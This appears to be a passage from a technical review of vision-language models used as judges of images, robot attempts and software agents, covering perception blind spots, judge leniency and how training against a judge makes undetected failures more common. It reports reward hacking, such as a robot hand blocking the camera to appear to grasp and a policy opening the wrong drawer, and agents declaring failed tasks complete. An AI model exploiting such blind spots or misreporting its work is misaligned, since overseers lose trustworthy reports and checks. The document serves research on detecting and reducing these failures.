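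A model can notice something in an image without being able to draw an accurate box around it. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about 80% of the closed questions on the same collection of images, so it used visual evidence that it couldn't locate precisely. Most of the targets were organs rather than small lesions, so the scores mainly reflect poor localization in general.

Cropping the image to the relevant region lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. GPT-5.5's accuracy on closed questions about anatomy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%, even though the crop was correct by construction. This is probably because a crop removes the surroundings needed to interpret what is left. Kimi-K3 did better with zooming in when it kept the whole image in view, so a judge should probably receive both the crop and the full image.

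Training helped more. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples that included correct boxes raised its overlap from 0.11 to 0.39. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder along with the language model, so we can't tell which of them had been limiting performance. Musinguzi and colleagues compared frozen chest X-ray encoders, so in their study the advantage of regional pretraining in finding abnormalities must come from the encoder.

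### Forms visible only as a whole

Some harmful content appears only in how harmless parts are arranged, such as a crowd that forms a banned symbol when seen from above. HumanSightBench includes a picture of a panda made of zigzag stripes. GPT-6 Astra identified it as a cat twice and as a tiger once, apparently relying on the ears and stripes instead of the outline. The model's overall score for recognizing contours was 68.9%.

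Older models missed nearly all of Li and colleagues' hidden words and objects until the pictures were made smaller, and the October 2026 study of hidden text found that current models still miss some of them. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families both averaged 58.0% when asked whether a silhouette was symmetrical, the same score a model would get by always answering "false". The two families have similarly designed encoders, which may explain why they fail on the same tasks. But the comparison is observational, and the models have other things in common, such as training on web text.

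This weakness is well established for artificial pictures and involves both the encoder and the language model. How often it matters in practice is less clear, because few ordinary photographs contain such forms. People may exploit it to get a picture past a moderator.

### Defects without a common name

Shahgir and colleagues found that models compare things by naming them, and often fail to use evidence about shapes that have no name. A judge would therefore be more likely to miss a safety guard that is closed but slightly crooked on its hinges than one that is broken, even if the judge's patch tokens encoded both equally well.

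The planted errors in generated pictures fit this prediction loosely. Khan and colleagues found that judges had the most trouble with physically implausible scenes, such as a shadow pointing towards the light. A person can describe that fault in a sentence, but there is no name for it. Khan and colleagues suggest that detecting such errors requires deeper reasoning about physics, which is at least as good an explanation.

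In radiology, blind spots are hard to distinguish from ambiguous cases. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the accuracy of three human readers ranged from 58.8% to 81.3%, and Gemma 4 26B reached 69.0%. When trained readers disagree this much, a model's "error" may be a defensible reading. Models can also answer some of the questions without the image, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge saw the abnormality.

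The laboratory evidence for this class is good, but these studies did not test welds, straps or hinges. If a factory has its own term for a fault, fine-tuning the judge on photographs labelled with that term is worth trying, because learning names helped Shahgir and colleagues' models.

### Written words that contradict the object

Encoders trained on captions tend to read text in images well, but a judge can still make mistakes when that text is unexpected.

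A judge may read the word that should be in an image instead of the one that is there. One HumanSightBench picture has a jagged speech bubble with the letters "cirto". Four models all read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in each of three tries. The best score on recognizing text content was 45.3%. A judge that corrects misprints in this way could approve a label with a wrong digit in the dose or a warning sign with a missing word. Khan and colleagues planted similar errors in generated pictures, including "COEFEE" on a shop sign and a biohazard symbol in place of the radioactivity symbol. Judges often missed errors in text and symbols even when they had a correct picture for comparison.

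The "cirto" example looks like the effect of a language prior, but Su and colleagues didn't probe the models' internal vectors. An encoder that blurs small letters would also make the language model default to the most likely word.

The judge may also give more weight to a legible label than to the object it is attached to, such as a drum marked "water" with corrosion and a burn around its valve. A similarity scorer probably gives a higher score when a printed word matches the caption, whatever the object is. For a generative judge, the label is one more piece of text that supports a conclusion, like the inspection note about the guard. This second prediction is the least certain of all, and no safety-domain measurement in these studies supports it.

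### Dangers that a judge should catch

By the same reasoning, judges should be good at spotting flames, a gun pointed at the camera or a person lying in the road. These are large, usually near the centre of the image, and have common names. They are also unusual enough that people mention them in captions, so training rewards an encoder for recording them.

The measurements agree with this prediction, though most are indirect. Even contrastive models rarely choose a caption that names the wrong object, and recent generative models did best on the MMVP pattern that tests whether a feature is present. In Khan and colleagues' generated pictures, judges were best at catching scenes with obviously mismatched elements. The low rate of unsafe pictures that got past OpenAI's safeguards also fits the prediction, but it reflects all the safeguards, not just the judge.

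Recognizing a knife isn't enough to tell whether a picture shows a threat or a kitchen. A judge that relies on prominent objects will probably also flag harmless pictures that contain them.

If obvious dangers make up most of a test set, a high overall detection rate can hide the other failures.

The table gives predictions for each class. Confidence refers to whether a judge would repeatedly miss the class, not to how often the hazard occurs.

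| Class | Likely cause | Where the loss mostly occurs | Safety-domain evidence | Recent models (2025–2026) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of a small part | Captions omit it; few pixels | Resizing and encoder | None specific | Still make errors | Moderate |
| Left, right and orientation | Viewing conventions; changes of viewpoint | After the encoder | Radiology | Best models handle plain left and right; harder cases fail | High for conventions, low for plain left and right |
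| Absence | Captions omit it; models ignore "not" | Text side of similarity scorers; unclear in others | Omitted details in assistance to blind people | Still make errors | Moderate |
| Number | Captions rarely count | Mostly after the encoder | None | Fail on large numbers | High for large numbers, low for up to four |
| Who does what to whom | Matching rarely depends on word order | Similarity score | None | Too few questions to tell | High for similarity scorers, low for generative judges |
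| Small or peripheral objects | Resizing; focus on the centre | Before and inside the encoder | Radiology | Locate structures poorly | High for small inputs, moderate otherwise |
| Forms visible only as a whole | Fine detail dominates | Encoder and language model | None | Still fail | High for artificial pictures |
| Defects without a common name | Models compare by naming | Mostly after the encoder | Radiology, but ambiguous | Small models fail; little evidence on large ones | Low to moderate |
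| Unexpected or contradictory words | Language prior; text is an easy cue | Probably after the encoder | None specific | Misread unexpected words | Moderate for misprints, low for false labels |
| Prominent dangers with names | Captions mention them | Little loss | Moderation of generated images | Usually catch them | Moderate to high that judges catch them |

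## Robots and software agents checked or trained by judges that read images

A judge checking whether a robot arm has closed the guard on a press has to detect that the guard moved, that the latch caught, and that the guard was still shut at the end of the attempt. It should also detect whether the arm knocked a wrench into the machine along the way. Judges of software agents face the same kind of task with screenshots. They have to distinguish a saved file from one that is only open in an editor, and detect a changed setting that nobody asked for.

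Training on captions gives an encoder little direct reward for any of this. Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely say what comes before or after. Contact may show in only a few pixels, and the caption "a robot arm closing a guard" fits the picture whether or not the latch has caught. Whether the task is complete depends on the instruction, which the encoder usually doesn't receive. Side effects tend to happen away from the object a caption would name.

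An encoder can still record where the guard is in each frame, but the language model has to work out how its position changed. Shahgir and colleagues found that models tend to compare things by naming them, and a guard has the same name before and after it moves. Fine-tuning doesn't always update the encoder. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, and Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, both kept the vision encoder frozen when training robot judges.

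### Whether a robot succeeded

For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. On the assembly of small parts, where success depends on contact, no model scored above 0.60.

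Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when the outcome depends on how an object moves and badly when it depends on contact. The low assembly scores support this, but they drew the general rule from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol. Gemma 4 31B also reached 0.95 on one of the easiest sources, even though that source includes staged grasping errors. The assembly clips may be hard partly because a judge has to know the parts.

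The same reading of errors also found a tendency to assume success. In one case, Gemma 4's reasoning never settled whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but the model still answered that the robot had succeeded. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so too little reasoning doesn't explain the errors.

Chen's judge is newer and receives ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a type of robot from its training data, but 78.2% on new robots in new laboratories, where the model it started from scored 79.4%. In *FailBench*, all five detectors that developers had fine-tuned for robot failures also scored below their original models, three of them by 4 to 9 points. A judge's score on the robots and laboratories it was trained on is therefore a poor guide to how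 it will do on others.

Collisions are a harder test of contact. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) simulated a robot sharing rooms with a person. They gave GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models frames from three moments in each clip and asked them to classify the clip as safe, a collision with the person or a collision with the surroundings. On average across models and input types, the models recognized 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings, compared with 33% for guessing. They classified more than three quarters of the safe clips correctly, so their errors tended to be collisions labeled as safe.

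### Whether a software agent finished its task

Judges of software agents also accept too many failed attempts. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels of 1,302 attempts at web tasks. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had failed.

Side effects were much harder to detect. When GPT-4o mini warned of one, it was right only about 7% of the time. It caught 76% of side effects when it received only the agent's actions and reasoning, but 32% when it also received the final screenshot. Precision barely changed, so the screenshot mostly made the judge warn less often. A final screenshot can easily leave out a side effect that happened on an earlier page.

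Newer judges have the same leniency. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts across web, mobile and desktop systems. On a hard subset, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The judges were much more likely to accept a failed attempt that the agent had declared complete than to reject a successful one, and they relied more on the agent's written account than on the screen. The hard subset comes mostly from attempts that human annotators had first disagreed about, so it overstates how often judges err on ordinary work. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found the same leniency in more than 13 families of models across web, desktop and robot tasks, and extra computation at the time of judging didn't remove it.

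*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and separately checks for side effects. The table compares it with two earlier judges on 106 web attempts that outside annotators labelled. Figures are in percent.

| Judge | Model | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected |
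|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8 | 31 |

Rosset and colleagues credit the design rather than the stronger model. The table supports this only partly, because switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 accounts for more than half of the drop from 60% to 8%. The design accounts for the rest, but the new judge also rejects successful attempts most often.

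Even with an 8% false-acceptance rate, more than a third of the attempts the new judge accepts would be failures, because so few attempts succeed. The accuracy figures imply that only about 17% of these attempts succeeded. Out of 100 attempts, the new judge would accept about 12 of the 17 successes and 7 of the 83 failures. With the original WebVoyager judge, over three quarters of accepted attempts would be failures.

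### Perception, reasoning and missing evidence

Wrong verdicts can have causes other than poor vision. *CUARewardBench* (2025) sorted the errors of one open judge, GLM-4.5V. Faulty reasoning accounted for 35.8%, misread screenshots for 30.2%, misunderstood actions for 17.0% and lack of knowledge for 15.1%. In the remaining 1.9%, the screen didn't contain the answer. For example, one task was to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but the screenshot didn't show the file's size.

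The judge had to infer the agent's actions from consecutive screenshots, so some of the errors counted as misunderstood actions may be failures to detect a change from one to the next. The percentages come from only 53 errors by a single model. Even so, they make it implausible that a better encoder alone would fix most of the errors.

Examples from *AgentRewardBench* show how the causes of judges' errors differ. In one, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the wrong product but wrote that it was the right one, and a judge can't catch this without the screenshot. In another, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. A sharper image wouldn't have corrected that judge's reading of the task.

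Comparing models with a human on the same images helps to separate poor perception from missing evidence. In the collision study, an expert did better overall than every model. The expert's best macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false detections, was 74, and the best model's was 56. But the expert also did badly on collisions with the surroundings when given only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head. Neither camera covered the robot's whole body, so some of those errors would remain even with a perfect encoder.

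### What selection leaves behind

Developers often use a judge's verdicts to decide which actions to keep. This removes the failures the judge can detect, so the failures it can't detect make up a larger share of the actions that remain.

Suppose 89% of an agent's actions are good, 10% fail visibly and 1% fail in a way the judge can't detect. The judge approves every good action and catches 95% of the visible failures. Out of 1,000 actions, it approves 890 good ones, 5 visible failures and all 10 undetectable ones. Filtering with the judge is still worthwhile because it cuts the failure rate from 11% to 1.7%, but the share of failures that are undetectable rises from 9% to 67%.

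A second, independent pass by the same judge would raise the unseen share to about 98%.

### When an agent trains against the judge

Training can make a particular kind of failure more common, whereas selection can't create new failures. In the best-known example, from 2017, researchers used human judgments to train a robot hand to grasp objects. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the judges because they had only one viewpoint, and the hand hid the evidence they needed. Since the judges were people, the failure wasn't due to a flaw in a vision encoder.

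In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The rewards came from Robometer, a vision-language model that scores recordings of robots. The success rate rose, but so did the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead. As a control, they trained the same policy with rewards based on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task.

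The table gives percentages before and after training. The policies learned in simulation and then ran on a real robot without further training. The last row shows a remedy described below.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
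| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Neither the success rate nor the usual test of a judge would have revealed the problem. The usual test pairs a random success with a random failure, and Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. But most failures achieve little and are easy to recognize. When the test includes only wrong-drawer failures, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance.

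Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that maximizes reward while staying close to the initial policy. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) its reward, the best new policy gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. When β is large, a kind of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Both kinds of outcome therefore grow at the expense of the attempts that achieve little, even though successes score slightly higher.

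The formula also implies that unseen failures increase more when training has more visible failures to remove. With a yes-or-no judge and a very small β, training produces the same mix of outcomes as selection. In the earlier example, unseen failures could rise only from 1% to 1.1% of actions because visible failures were already rare. A weaker agent might start with 20% good actions, 70% visible failures and 10% unseen failures. After training, the mix would be about 60%, 10% and 30%, so good actions and unseen failures would both triple. Real training can also discover new behaviour, which the formula doesn't cover.

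Before training on a second task, cube stacking, the team predicted which of three arrangements would produce this effect. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The correct prediction makes the explanation much more convincing than a fit to the drawer results alone would.

The vision encoder may not have caused this error. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It seems to have detected that a drawer was opening but failed to match the instruction to the right drawer. The researchers didn't probe the model's vectors, so they can't tell whether the encoder separated the two drawers clearly.

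More accurate judges generally train better robots. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with rewards from three sources and tested it in 20 trials per task after each. The arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials before training, 10% after training with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 50% with Lee and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter judge and 75% with human rewards. But high average accuracy didn't protect against one kind of error. When Luo and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter judge for the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points.

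In other cases the true success rate doesn't rise at all. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot policy trained only on a vision-language model's verdicts about an assembly task. The predicted reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Extra cameras help if the model can combine their views. In the collision study, adding two outside views raised GPT-5.5's score for detecting contact with the person from 61.5 to 72.6, and for contact with the surroundings from 34.7 to 43.1. The Gemini model designed for robotics didn't benefit. *FailBench* gives an example of a judge failing to combine views. One camera made some grapes appear to be in the gripper while two others showed them on the table, and the judge still answered that the robot had succeeded.

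Judges also do better with more frames. On unfamiliar robots, Chen's judge ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with its full input and 78% of the time with just the final frame. The full input also included additional cameras, which may explain part of the difference.

Zooming has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash marked the region needed to determine the outcome, then judged a crop of it. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, for an average gain of 2.3 points. The gain was almost 11 points on one simulated source but only about 2 on assembly. A majority vote of the three best models also gained only about 2 points, at roughly three times the cost.

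A judge can often check a software agent's result directly. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can read files and databases as well as screenshots, and can abstain. The table compares it, in percent, with an ordinary screenshot judge that uses the same model.

| Test | Failures accepted, screenshot judge | Failures accepted, VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
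| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 15.4 | 7.7 | 82 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9 | 13.9 | 78 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8 | 5.4 | 70 |

Access to files lets the judge confirm that an edit was saved, which a screenshot of the editor can't prove, but this access explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed it on AndroidWorld, the judge decided fewer cases and recognized fewer successes, but it didn't accept more failures as successes. Its rules about evidence and its freedom to abstain probably account for much of the improvement.

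Some of the accepted "failures" on OSWorld may be real successes. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people rechecked attempts rejected by the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. One found 37 successes and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34.

A simpler way to accept fewer failures is to require the judge to be more confident before it accepts an attempt. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and reports far fewer false acceptances. The threshold can't help when the judge is confidently wrong, as it would be about a failure that looks just like success.

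Luo and colleagues changed the images instead. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. A robot that had wrongly opened the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. This nearly eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures without reducing success (last row of the drawer table). Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help. The method needs a simulator, and it removes side effects from the images, so a developer who cares about knocked-over objects needs a separate check for them.

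They also propose a test that developers can run before training, including on a real robot. The developer records the initial policy's attempts, has people label the kinds of failure, and compares the judge's average score for each kind with its average score for the attempts that kind could replace. If the failure scores higher, it is likely to become more common during training. The test needed between 120 and 512 attempts and predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, though they made two of those predictions after training. It only covers kinds of failure that already occur and that the labellers can recognize.

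Human annotators also miss things. After seeing the reasoning of Rosset and colleagues' judge, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The person labelling 200 robot videos that Chen collected from public datasets couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. Human checkers therefore need more evidence than the judge had, such as another camera angle, the saved file or the machine itself.

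Developers should also examine a random sample of the actions the judge approved, because these include the failures it missed. In the example with 905 approved actions, a developer would have to check about 240 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 missed failures.
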